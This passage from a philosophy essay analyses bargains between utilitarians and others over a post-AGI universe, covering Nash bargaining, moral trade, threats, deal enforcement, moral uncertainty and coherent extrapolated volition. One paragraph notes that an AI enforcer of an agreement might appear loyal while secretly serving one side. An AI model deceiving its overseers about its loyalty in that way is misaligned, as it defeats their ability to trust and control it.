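| 99.05% | 0.9905 | 0.95 | 0.8905 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| 99.1% | 0.991 | 0.90 | 0.891 × 0 = 0 |

The utilitarians' share can rise to 99% without the preservationists losing anything they want, so the Nash product keeps rising until then. Beyond 99%, the preservationists lose a tenth of everything they want with each extra tenth of a percentage point, and the product falls quickly. At 99.1% they would do just as well by fighting. The Nash solution is therefore the 99/1 division.

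The weaker side ends up with nearly all the resources because the stronger side has no use for them. In a less lopsided example, Tomasik gives the ecologists an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, and uses a curved frontier of possible agreements. The Nash solution gives them about 88 and 34 respectively. Other bargaining solutions assume different things about fairness and can lead to different agreements, so the model is better for showing that both sides could gain than for predicting how they would share the gain.

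### When values rise faster or slower than resources

The 99/1 result depends on the preservationists being easy to satisfy. If they also have a linear view, and want as many human lives as possible in every galaxy, the two scores always add up to 1. The utilitarians will not accept less than 10% of resources, and the preservationists will not accept less than 90%, so the only acceptable division gives both sides what they would expect from fighting. Tomasik makes the same point with a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser. If one has a two-thirds chance of winning and the other has a one-third chance, both are indifferent between fighting and dividing resources in those proportions.

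They can still have a reason to settle if conflict would destroy resources. If a war would destroy 20% of the resources, fighting would be worth 0.08 to the utilitarians and 0.72 to the preservationists. The Nash solution splits the saved 0.2 equally, for final scores of 0.18 and 0.82. If war would destroy a fraction *c* of the resources, the acceptance rule becomes *s* > *p*(1 − *c*).

People with linear views may also gain by swapping different kinds of resources. In another of Tomasik's examples, one faction needs stars to power happy simulations and the other needs rocky planets to make steel for paperclips, so each can give up what it needs less. A few such swaps could matter a lot, but they don't help two groups that want the same stars.

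An agent may refuse even a proportional division if the value it places on resources rises faster than their quantity. Tomasik imagines an agent for whom the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent only a quarter of the maximum value, while a 50% chance of all the matter is worth half. The agent would prefer a guaranteed share to a probability *p* of winning everything only if the share exceeded the square root of *p*, which is about 71% when *p* is 50%. A classical utilitarian could be in this position if one enormous mind would feel more pleasure than many smaller ones made from the same matter. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare. Even they would accept the 99/1 division if their chance of winning were 10%, because 0.99 squared is about 0.98.

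Most people are closer to the opposite extreme, since each doubling of their wealth matters to them about as much as the one before it, or less. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers two great powers that each have an even chance of dominating the other. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it controls, it values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An even split would give it 5,000, fifty times as much.

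*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that the prospect of far greater resources can reduce incentives for conflict, even if dividing them is zero-sum. That is plausible for the two powers in this example, whose fear of ending up with 1 unit outweighs the appeal of going from 5,000 to 10,000. But it doesn't reduce the incentive for two groups that value resources linearly, because a tenfold increase in resources also makes the gamble of conflict ten times as valuable.

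### Moral trade

People can also reach agreements without the threat of conflict. In a moral trade, people with different moral views make an exchange that improves the world by each party's own standards. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian for the sake of animals. Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think that animals matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat if she gives 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone, but both think the exchange makes the world better.

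Even opponents can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for it. If the donations would cancel out, both would prefer to send the whole $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can still work if they disagree somewhat about the facts. If each thinks their own campaign is twice as effective as the other's, each will see the two donations together as equivalent to $500 for their own side. They should still trade if each thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

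Ord analyses such cases by plotting how good each option is according to each party's moral view, and marking the default, which is what would happen without a trade. Each party will accept only options at least as good as the default by its own standards. Someone torn between two moral theories faces a similar comparison, except that there is no default.

Sometimes no single option is better for both parties than making no agreement. Two people might achieve far more by working together on one project, yet each might slightly prefer working alone on their own project to helping with the other's. They could toss a coin and both work on the winner's project, or one could help the other in return for a donation to a cause of the helper's choice. Two groups that each wanted the whole universe could likewise agree on a lottery to avoid a war.

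Moral trade requires two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul is avoiding meat, which Ord calls factual trust, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. Inspections and deposits can help with factual trust, but nobody can inspect what would have happened without the trade. People might start eating meat so that someone will pay them to stop. A utilitarian who offered to spare the Milky Way would face the same problem of counterfactual trust, since the offer has value only if they might otherwise have converted it.

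### Dividing galaxies and sharing them

Forethought's "Convergence and Compromise" applies moral trade to the far future. Suppose most people would be content with a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while a smaller group wants to maximise total well-being. The two groups could agree on a version of Bostrom's preserve in which the majority gets the Milky Way and the minority gets every other accessible galaxy. This would be close to ideal for both. Forethought thinks the minority could reach this outcome through trade even if it started with much less power.

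People could also trade on differences other than location. Some may want resources soon, to benefit people alive now, while others are happy to wait. Some may accept distant galaxies that aliens might already occupy, in return for a larger claim. A utilitarian with a linear view should be willing to accept distant, delayed and risky resources, as long as the expected amount of pleasure is high enough.

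Two groups can also use the same resources to satisfy both sets of values. If hedonists want bliss and another group values wisdom most, they could agree to create beings that are both blissful and wise. Forethought calls this a "hybrid good". If each group owns half the universe and the hybrid is 99% as good as the best alternative by both standards, the agreement raises each group's outcome from 50% to 99% of what it could achieve with the whole universe.

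For two groups with equal shares, that is close to the greatest possible gain, because even a perfect hybrid can only double each group's score. A hundredfold gain would require a hundred groups to find something nearly ideal by all their standards, which is very unlikely to exist. Hedonists also have reason to expect poor hybrids. Using the earlier illustrative figure, if human-like lives are a thousandth as efficient as hedonium, a universe full of them would be much worse for a hedonist than half a universe of hedonium.

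People with similar values may still find it hard to trade. Two people who care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. The same could be true of two classical utilitarians who disagree about which experiences are most pleasant. Both want to fill every galaxy with hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, but each may see little value in the other's version.

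Relatively few people today have strong views about distant galaxies, which helps a utilitarian who wants to trade. But this may change as people get richer, because they satisfy the desires that take little money and turn to ones that can absorb any amount, such as making more copies of themselves. Forethought points out that the timing of a bargain matters a great deal, since a group that would settle for one galaxy now might later want a billion.

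### Threats

Bargaining can also make things worse than if the parties had never met. In Forethought's example, Alice doesn't care about animals and Bob cares about them a lot. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether he agrees or refuses, he would have preferred a world without Alice.

In the Nash model, threats work by lowering what the victim can expect if talks fail. Take the case where both sides have linear views, war destroys 20% of resources, and the utilitarians get 18% in a deal made without threats. Suppose their opponents can credibly commit to creating suffering if there is no deal, enough to cancel out a tenth of the maximum possible pleasure, without losing anything themselves. Fighting is then worth −0.02 to the utilitarians instead of 0.08, and the Nash solution gives them only 13% of resources. Hedonists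 are easy to threaten because anyone who can build minds can create suffering, which hedonists badly want to prevent.

The easily satisfied preservationists have much less reason to make threats, because they already get everything they want with 1% of resources.

Extortion only moves resources around if nobody carries out a threat, but people may carry out a failed threat to protect their reputation. Suppose that 95% of the universe is hedonium and 5% goes to executed threats. If a unit of resources can produce as much suffering as pleasure, the total value is 90% of the maximum. If it can produce ten times as much suffering as pleasure, the total falls to 45%. Forethought therefore considers it worth giving up a lot to prevent such threats. It doubts that groups would all agree on a legal system that reliably prevented them, and notes that public research on threats is scarce, partly because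 learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

### Goods that everyone values a little

Trade between two linear views yields little, but a deal among a million people can yield much more. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (February 2026) describes a scenario in which a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with "consensium", meaning whatever best satisfies the values they all share. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as the same amount of consensium.

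Without a deal, each person fills their own galaxy with simulations of themselves, which they value as much as a thousand galaxies of consensium, the shared good. If all million people agree to make consensium instead, each gets a million galaxies of it, which is a thousand times better by everyone's own standards. If people value the shared good at a fraction *m* of their private one, the deal becomes worthwhile once at least 1/*m* people take part.

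Consensium is what economists call a public good, because people benefit from it whether or not they contribute to it. In this case the benefit is moral, since they want it to exist. But everyone would prefer that others contribute. Someone who secretly went back to making simulations of themselves would lose one galaxy of consensium and gain something they valued a thousand times as much.

Governments have traditionally solved this problem by taxing people. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would allow voluntary contracts to replace taxes, but found free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. People might even alter their own minds so that they no longer valued the shared good and had no reason to contribute. Forethought therefore tentatively favours spreading power widely under a government that can tax people for goods they vote for.

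The argument also depends on whether people spend more on a goal when it becomes cheaper to achieve. Many donors today seem to give a fixed share of their income, and rarely give much more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. People like this would spend no more on consensium even if a deal made it a million times cheaper.

What people would agree to make matters more to a classical utilitarian. If everyone places even a one-in-a-million value on pleasure for its own sake, a million people might fund hedonium together. But they may share other values that they care about more. Forethought gives the example of nationalists who value their nation's benefit a hundred times as much as consensium. If a billion people share their nationality and ten billion people could fund consensium, the nationalists do ten times better by making a deal among themselves. People might also agree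 to fill space with happy humans or keep it as a nature reserve, and a utilitarian would get little or nothing from either.

### Bargains follow power

None of these models bases shares on what people deserve. Tomasik admits that compromises weighted by power amount to "might makes right" and sees no way around this. Political philosophers have long objected to this approach. *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle* (Otsuka, 2025) quotes John Rawls's view that political justice cannot give to people "according to their threat advantage", because accidents of history should not shape the basic terms on which people live together.

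How much the preservationists get depends heavily on power. They keep their 1% of resources as long as the utilitarians' chance of winning is below about 98%. If that chance rises to 99.9%, the Nash solution gives the preservationists about 0.05% of resources, which is only 5% of what they want, even though their moral claim and the benefit they would get from a full 1% are unchanged.

A smaller demand is safer for the preservationists. If one galaxy in a hundred billion would satisfy them, the utilitarians would have to be almost certain of victory before they had any reason to offer less. This gives the preservationists some security, but only if they can resist.

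A maximiser can agree to a compromise without thinking its terms are just. But such an agreement doesn't assure the people inside the preserve that they have a right to their share. A classical utilitarian could not honestly give them that assurance, because classical utilitarianism includes no such right.

### Those who are not at the table

Beings without power get nothing from these bargains unless somebody with power cares about them. Forethought notes that much past moral progress happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens cannot do any of this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them every day. Designers might build digital minds that never complain, and people who do not yet exist cannot object to being left out.

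The usual reply is that others can bargain for those who can't bargain for themselves. Tomasik suggests that people who want to reduce suffering could give up stars and planets they might otherwise have won, in exchange for software owners using slightly less efficient algorithms that don't cause pain. If most people don't care about digital minds and treating them better takes few resources, a small group that does care could achieve a lot.

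Classical utilitarians would be natural advocates for such beings. In the 99/1 example, they could offer the preservationists slightly more than 1% in return for a ban on cruelty within the preserve. But preservationists who already had everything they wanted might see no reason to accept, so the utilitarians would do better to include the ban in the original terms. Advocates also have only their own bargaining power, since the beings they represent add nothing to it, however numerous they are.

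Trades can also harm people who take no part in them, by those people's own moral standards. Ord thinks moral trade would still do more good than harm if people with many different views took part. That is less reassuring when only two powerful groups are dividing everything.

### Preferences about the whole universe

A preserve works well for people whom Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* (April 2026) calls "easygoers", who may want a flourishing Milky Way but don't mind much what happens elsewhere. It does not work for "rivals", who might want all of space left untouched or filled with minds like their own. In Forethought's model, the easygoers bid for nearby galaxies, and altruists who want to fill space with flourishing beings compete with the rivals for the rest. If the altruists and rivals are equally common and equally rich, the altruists can expect about half of the distant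 resources.

Even a weak preference about the whole universe can change a bargain. Suppose the preservationists get 90% of their value from their first 1% of resources, and the other 10% depends on how much of the remaining universe stays free of hedonium. They still have a 90% chance of winning a fight. The Nash solution then gives the utilitarians about 55% of resources, instead of 99%. If half the preservationists' value depends on the rest of the universe, the utilitarians get only about 15%.

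This is a serious problem for the division into a preserve and a hedonium universe. The preservationists are likely to get everything by fighting, so they need a good reason to give up even things they care about slightly. Surveys would have to measure how many people have such preferences and how strong they are.

Some people may not drop their objections to hedonium for any amount of resources. Tomasik discusses sacred values, such as attachment to a holy site. Offering people money to give up a sacred value tends to make them less willing to compromise, though they may accept a concession on another sacred value. A utilitarian might be more likely to reach a compromise by promising never to build hedonium within sight of Earth than by offering more planets.

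A majority could also ban hedonium everywhere. Forethought warns that majority rule lets people prohibit things they mildly dislike but a minority values enormously. To avoid this, a utilitarian minority would need a way to buy out weak objections, or a constitution that protected its right to use its own share.

### Whether a maximiser would keep the deal

Once the utilitarians have 99% of resources, they still have a reason to take the last 1%, because they want to maximise value. Ord concedes that, without enforcement or damage to reputation, most forms of consequentialism imply that it is wrong for a consequentialist to keep their side of a deal. The easily satisfied preservationists are not similarly tempted, because they already have all they want.

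Fighting is worth 0.9 to the preservationists. If the utilitarians might later break the deal and leave them with nothing, the deal's expected value to them equals the probability that it holds, so they should refuse it unless that probability is above 90%. The utilitarians would gain from a deal with only an 11% chance of holding, even if its collapse left them with nothing.

This gives the utilitarians a strong reason to bind themselves. They get 0.1 without a credible promise and 0.99 with one, so they should be willing to give up almost 89% of the maximum value to make their promise credible. Making a binding promise is their best option at the time, even though it may later stop them from doing what would then be best.

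Repeated dealings are the simplest way to enforce a compromise. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) gives the example of two clubs that promote rival text editors at the same fair. Each can help organise the fair or work only on its own booth. Whatever the other does, a club does better this year by working only on its own booth. But each scores 7.5 if both do this and 10 if both help with the fair. A club that expects to return next year has a reason to help, because the other can retaliate if it doesn't.

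That reason disappears when one side can win permanently in a single move. Forethought suggests that rival powers could grow in step, so that neither becomes strong enough to do this. Each would need to see what the other was doing, have time to respond to small violations, and care enough about the future to want cooperation to continue. Secret weapons or a sudden breakthrough could ruin the arrangement.

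Even a weak deterrent can protect a small preserve. If the preserve is one galaxy in a hundred billion and the utilitarians would lose everything in a failed attack, attacking is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below one in a hundred billion. But the deterrent has to put the utilitarians' own galaxies at risk, because they would have little reason to hold back if they stood to lose only a few spaceships.

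Advanced AI might make stronger commitments possible. Each side could hand control of its forces to AI systems that would enforce the agreement even against their builders, or the two sides could jointly build an enforcer that neither controlled. Either arrangement would be hard to verify, since a system that appeared loyal to the agreement might secretly serve one side. The enforcer would also be so powerful that capturing it would be worth more than capturing anything else. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination of these methods would work, but expects leaders to distrust untested methods.

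Distance is another problem. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, is about 110 million light years across. Even at the speed of light, a delegate from its edge would take 55 million years to reach a meeting at the centre, and news of the result would take as long to get back. Tomasik therefore thinks the best time to divide the universe is before anyone sends out the first probes. Each galaxy could also contain members of every faction, so they could watch one another locally. Even so, the agreement would have to last for billions of years while the minds meant to keep it changed.

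A utilitarian may have reasons to keep a promise that nobody can enforce. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay recommends becoming someone who really wants to help people with other values, because deceivers can give themselves away without noticing. Like Sidgwick's warnings about secrecy, this reason no longer applies once there is nobody left to deceive.

A more speculative reason to keep the deal remains even then. In a section of that essay, Caspar Oesterheld discusses "superrationality", the idea that someone should cooperate because others who reason the same way will probably make the same choice. People on Earth may not be similar enough for this to matter much, but a sufficiently large universe might contain many agents with different values who think about such decisions exactly as the utilitarian does. If the utilitarian breaks the deal, that is evidence that those agents are breaking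 deals with utilitarians elsewhere. Whether this is a good reason to keep a promise depends on whether people should act on evidence about choices they cannot influence, which decision theorists dispute.

The safest time to arrange enforcement is while each side still fears losing. In Forethought's example of the two great powers, an even split appeals to both only while each has roughly an 8% to 92% chance of winning. As the odds grow more lopsided, the stronger side gains less from a deal and has less reason to submit to an enforcer. A preservationist who wants a secure preserve should therefore ask for it early, and a utilitarian with only a 10% chance of winning at that point should be eager to agree.

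## Uncertainty about what is valuable as a reason for compromise

The bargains so far were between people who disagreed, but one person can face a similar conflict alone. Someone might think that classical utilitarianism is probably true and still suspect that human life matters for its own sake, however little pleasure it yields per unit of resources. If they had to decide what happens to the universe, they would do so without knowing which view was right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, as opposed to uncertainty about facts, such as whether hedonium would feel anything.

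The simplest response is to act on whichever theory seems most likely. Someone who was 51% confident in utilitarianism would then fill everything with hedonium, however bad that was on the view they gave 49%. Newberry and Ord (2021) also point out in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that the result depends on how one counts theories. If you are 90% confident in utilitarianism, spread evenly over ten versions of it, and 10% confident in egoism, each version of utilitarianism gets 9% and you would act on egoism. Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, but it rules out compromise between two maximising theories, since each forbids anything short of its own best option.

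### Expected choiceworthiness

The most popular approach among philosophers treats moral uncertainty like uncertainty about the weather. Each theory scores every option for choiceworthiness, the strength of the reasons for choosing it. You multiply each score by your credence in the theory (how likely you think it is to be true, from 0 to 1), add up the results for each option and pick the option with the highest total, called its expected choiceworthiness. With two theories and a credence of *p* in the first, this total is *p* times the option's score on the first plus (1 − *p*) times its score on the second.

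Suppose the two theories are classical utilitarianism and a human-centred theory that values the continuation of human life and projects. There are three possible futures. In one of them, the divided future, people keep a large preserve while everything else becomes hedonium. The scores are invented.

| Future | Utilitarian score | Human-centred score | Expected choiceworthiness at 50% credence |
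|---|---|---|---|
| All hedonium | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| All human | 1 | 100 | 50.5 |
| Divided | 99 | 95 | 97 |

For a credence of *p* in utilitarianism, the totals are 100*p* for all hedonium, 100 − 99*p* for all human and 95 + 4*p* for the divided future. The divided future beats the all-human one when 103*p* is greater than 5, so when *p* is above about 5%. It beats all hedonium when 96*p* is less than 95, so when *p* is below about 99%. Someone who finds utilitarianism rather implausible and someone who is nearly convinced of it should therefore both choose the divided future.

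The divided future does so well because it scores highly on both theories. A mediocre compromise that scored, for example, 45 on each theory would never have the highest expected choiceworthiness, because it would stay at 45 at every credence, while the better of the two extremes never falls below about 50. Newberry and Ord count this against the method, because many people would prefer a future that is tolerable on both theories to one that is dreadful on one of them.

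### Comparing stakes across theories

The calculation treats one point on the utilitarian scale as worth the same as one point on the human-centred scale, though neither theory justifies this. Each score is roughly a percentage of the best outcome its theory allows. A utilitarian could object that the utilitarian numbers should be far bigger, because the happiness of 10³⁶ minds or more is at stake, compared with the projects of a few billion people.

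If we multiply all the utilitarian scores by a billion, a convinced utilitarian would still make the same choices, because the three scores keep the same proportions. But the all-hedonium future now beats the divided future by a billion points if utilitarianism is true, and loses to it by only 95 if the human-centred theory is true. The all-hedonium future therefore wins for any credence in utilitarianism above about one in ten million. Even someone who thought utilitarianism almost certainly false would have to convert the Milky Way to hedonium. If we multiply the human-centred scores by a billion instead, the all-human future wins unless the credence in the human-centred theory is below about one in fifty million.

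The case for the divided future depends on an exchange rate between theories, and philosophers have no accepted way to set one. Some doubt that one exists even in principle. The example also illustrates what philosophers call fanaticism, in which a theory you think is very probably false determines your decisions because its stakes are so high.

One solution is to rescale the theories' scores to have the same spread, usually measured by the standard deviation. In the table the spreads are already almost equal (about 46 for each theory), so the divided future wins over nearly the same range as before. Multiplying by a billion makes no difference because the rescaling cancels it.

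But the spread depends on which options are included. Suppose we add a universe of suffering that scores −10,000 for the utilitarian and 0 on the human-centred theory. Nobody would choose it, but it widens the utilitarian spread so much that equalising the spreads leaves almost no utilitarian difference between the other three futures. The divided future then beats the all-human one only if the credence in utilitarianism is above about 82%. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, suggest measuring the spread only among options that no alternative beats on every theory, which would exclude the universe of suffering. A utilitarian may still ask why the theories should have equal spreads if far more is at stake on one of them.

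### A parliament of theories

Other methods avoid the exchange rate. Nick Bostrom first suggested one of them, the moral parliament, in 2006. You imagine an assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote, and you do what they decide.

Newberry and Ord prefer a voting rule under which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This gives even a large majority a reason to negotiate with a small minority. To prevent an option with hardly any support from winning by luck, they add a trick that no real parliament could use. The delegates negotiate and vote in the belief that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

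With a 60% credence in utilitarianism, there would be 60 utilitarian delegates and 40 human-centred ones. If they made no deal, there would be a 60% chance of all hedonium and a 40% chance of the all-human future. That lottery is worth 60.4 to the utilitarian delegates and 40 to the others, by the scores in the table. The divided future is worth 99 and 95, so both groups should vote for it. The same is true for any credence between 5% and about 99%. Multiplying the utilitarian scores by a billion would not change either group's vote, because it adds no delegates and 99 billion is still better than 60.4 billion.

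The parliament also has weaknesses. If three theories are equally likely and rank three options in a cycle, two-thirds of the delegates can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so your choices would depend on which pair came up. If the parliament decides each question separately, delegates can't concede a minor issue in return for a major one. Settling every decision of your life at once would allow such trades, but it isn't practical. Newberry and Ord concede that specifying the parliament fully may be about as hard as designing the ideal government.

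A lottery also gives too much power to anyone who wants what everyone else dreads. A 2023 note in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* credits this objection to Thomas Cederborg. Suppose that 1% of the delegates want to create hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For the other 99%, a 1% chance of hell then outweighs a 99% chance of heaven, so they would do better to hand over everything in exchange for a promise not to create hell. Few people give 1% credence to a moral theory that favours creating hell, so the problem is more serious for a parliament of actual people than for an imagined one that represents a single person's moral uncertainty.

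### Bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave out the voting and apply the Nash bargaining solution directly, weighting each theory by your credence in it. You choose the option that maximises (gain on the first theory)^*p* × (gain on the second theory)^(1 − *p*), where *p* is your credence in the first theory. Both gains are measured from a disagreement point, which represents what happens without a deal. The options include lotteries between futures.

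Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by a billion increases every option's product by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, regard this resistance to fanaticism as one of the approach's main attractions.

The outcome in the example depends on the disagreement point. If this is set at the worst score that any of the three futures gets on each theory, it is 1 for utilitarianism and 0 for the human-centred view. The bargain is then the divided future for any credence in utilitarianism between 5% and about 99%. Above that, the bargain is a lottery, which at a credence of 99.9% gives a 90% chance of all hedonium and a 10% chance of the divided future.

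But theories don't negotiate, so there is no fact about what would happen if their talks broke down. We could equally well use a lottery as the disagreement point, giving the future each theory ranks highest a chance equal to your credence in that theory. The bargain then selects the divided future alone only for credences between about 20% and 90%. Outside that range, it mixes the divided future with one of the extremes. Choosing a disagreement point is much less dangerous than choosing an exchange rate that can be wrong by a factor of a billion, but it is still arbitrary.

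Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that their method treats dividing the galaxies equally and tossing a coin for all of them as equally good if both theories value resources linearly. This is a problem because people who want to hedge between moral views usually prefer an actual division.

The other problem is that the answer depends on how many decisions you consider together. In their example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism, under which the donation matters far more, and common-sense morality, under which the decision about killing does. Under the method, she should toss a coin for each choice if she considers them separately. If she considers them together, she should let the two die and spend the money on extinction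 risk, following each theory on the choice that matters more under it.

The same thing happens with galaxies. Suppose someone is evenly split between our two theories. If they decided about the Milky Way separately, they would toss a coin over whether to replace everyone in it with hedonium. If they made a single decision about the whole universe, they would leave the Milky Way to people. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that your options are whatever plans you can decide on now. Nobody can plan every choice for the rest of their life, but Jenny can easily consider her two choices together, and someone able to allocate galaxies could presumably consider them all at once.

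Their own version, the "moral marketplace", starts by giving each theory a share of your resources equal to your credence in it. Imaginary representatives of the theories then trade, but only if both sides gain. In one of their cases, Jane is torn between total utilitarianism and the view that having children is gravely wrong. If half her money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, the two cancel out, so the representatives agree to spend everything on bed nets against malaria. The marketplace would protect a human preserve very well, because with a hundred billion galaxies to allocate, even a 1% credence in the human-centred theory would give it a billion of them.

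This approach works less well when resources can't be divided. The representatives then get lottery tickets, and the three philosophers disagree about whether to follow the result of the draw.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. In the published version, quoted by Kaczmarek and colleagues, they conclude that bargaining is neither obviously superior nor clearly inferior. This dispute has limited bearing on the preserve, because the bargaining methods, the parliament and expected choiceworthiness with equalised scales all support the divided future across a wide range of credences. Only expected choiceworthiness with a very lopsided exchange rate opposes it.

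### Leaving the choice to humanity

All of these methods start from one person's credences, which may be badly wrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, proposed consulting everyone instead. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he suggested that a superintelligent AI should do what people would agree they want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

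He begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Moral questions require much longer extrapolations. People's extrapolated wishes may conflict, and the AI would act only where they cohere. Coherence depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a weak and confused preference among 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%.

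Yudkowsky originally proposed requiring less agreement to block a future than to steer humanity into a specific one. Under that rule, a universe of hedonium would be hard to bring about and easy to veto. But before he finished the essay, he decided that although such rules might suit a society people would like to live in, building them into the starting process could make the programmers' first attempt too hard to improve on.

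Eliezer Yudkowsky defends coherent extrapolated volition partly by asking what advice he would give to terrorists who were programming a superintelligence and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He wouldn't tell them to act on their deepest convictions, so he concludes that he shouldn't act on his own. Arbital gives the similar example of the ancient Greeks, who might have programmed a future full of glorious deaths in battle. A utilitarian can try the same test by imagining a deep ecologist in control of every galaxy. Most utilitarians would urge the ecologist to consult other people, so it would be awkward for them to refuse the same advice if they were in control.

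The proposal uses existing preferences only as the starting point for extrapolation, so it does not preserve them as they stand. Yudkowsky thinks something about the resulting future is guaranteed to horrify people today. The proposal is also not neutral, since, as he puts it, "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

For a classical utilitarian, deferring to humanity's considered wishes is a gamble. If those wishes could lead either to all hedonium or to the all-human future, it is better to secure a divided future, with a preserve for humans and hedonium elsewhere, unless the all-hedonium outcome is almost certain. Deferring to humanity looks much better if people might choose the divided future themselves on reflection.

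### Tomasik's critique

In *CEV*, Brian Tomasik made the utilitarian case against the proposal. He thought it would almost certainly never be carried out, because armies or companies would build advanced AI to serve their own values. Someone with unusual values would therefore do more good by promoting those values directly.

His deeper objection is that the result depends on arbitrary choices. One is whether to include only living humans or also animals, the dead, and people who might have been born. Any answer already reflects somebody's values. Another is how to extrapolate human wishes, which can be done in astronomically many ways. People's moral intuitions come from countless accidents of evolution and upbringing, so a small difference in which intuitions the procedure emphasised could change the outcome drastically.

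Arbital replies that a narrow starting group can correct itself. If people ought to care about animals, their extrapolated wishes will protect animals. Giving animals a vote from the start would be hard to undo and might have bizarre results. It adds that living humans are a simple group to agree on and could object to being left out. A utilitarian can accept the prediction that the group would correct itself. But favouring living humans because they could object makes influence depend on the power to protest, and an animal's suffering is just as bad if it can't protest.

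The third part of the critique is that a utilitarian would reject some of the likely results. Tomasik lists people who want to spread life regardless of the suffering, people who oppose hedonium, and people who believe that sinners should burn forever. Some of these views might disappear as people learned more, but he doubts all would. People have thought long and carefully about abortion, for example, and still disagree. He suggests that humanity's extrapolated wishes might lead to more suffering than an AI that turned everything into paperclips.

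Tomasik cares much more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness, so he is not speaking for classical utilitarians here. A classical utilitarian would prefer the paperclips only if suffering outweighed happiness in the human future. But the worry about cruelty applies to both views. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even on reflection, would want to own artificial beings as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests accepting the result only if the AI's builders would approve it, judging by their extrapolated wishes. Otherwise, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's wishes that would disregard everyone else if given the power. That might prevent a disaster, but it gives the builders a veto that the original proposal was meant to deny them.

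Tomasik later added a note saying that, as of 2013–2014, he had become more sympathetic to the spirit of the proposal and to compromise between value systems in general. He still thought the pure version unlikely and felt apprehensive about its conclusions. But he had come to see cooperation as accepting less than everything to avoid getting nothing. This is a practical reason to compromise, and he could accept it without becoming less sure of his values.

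### Whether reflection would lead to one view

Yudkowsky's proposal is most attractive if people would agree after thinking for long enough. In "Convergence and Compromise", Forethought doubts that they would. Reflection alone would produce a mostly great future only if most people with power reached an accurate view of what is good and also wanted to act on it.

The agreement we see today is weak evidence that this will happen. People with very different values all favour health and wealth because these are useful for almost any purpose. A hedonist and a preference utilitarian can work together to cure diseases, but once they have the technology to pursue their aims fully, the hedonist may want an undifferentiated bliss that leaves few preferences to satisfy. Even small differences in values can lead to very different futures as people become able to pursue their aims further.

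Past moral progress isn't much better as evidence, partly because we judge it by the values it produced. A total utilitarian might doubt that there has been so much progress. If American women had kept having at least four children each, as they did until the late nineteenth century, the United States would now have over a billion people to enjoy its prosperity.

Forethought's main argument is a dilemma about the nature of morality. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them, careful thinkers may well discover them, but the truth could be so strange that people wouldn't want to act on it, or even to learn it. If there are no such facts, people may readily act on their conclusions, but those who start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no reason to reach the same ones. Hedonium illustrates the first possibility, since even people who came to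 believe it was best might refuse to build it.

Two people who both become classical utilitarians may still want different futures. To want the same one, they would have to agree on what pleasure is, which physical structures produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best. Better science could settle which structures are most efficient, since that question is largely factual. Agreeing on the best experiences is harder, because the possibilities include vast numbers of experiences that no human has ever had. If no fact makes one of them the best, two people would pick the same one only by an extraordinary coincidence.

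A hedonist might answer that pleasure is obviously good to whoever feels it, so anyone who tried the best experiences would recognise them as the best. Forethought thinks this has some merit. But the best experiences might be so alien that nobody could have them and remain the same person, in which case people couldn't compare them by trying them.

So a utilitarian can't assume that a thoughtful humanity will come to favour hedonium, or their own version of it. MacAskill, one of the essay's two main contributors, once put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After weighing these arguments and the more hopeful ones about trade, he now puts it at 5% to 10%.

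### Keeping good options open

If nobody knows which future is best, it may be a mistake to choose one yet. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming first for a viatopia, a society well placed to reach an excellent future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up and climb to higher ground for a better view.

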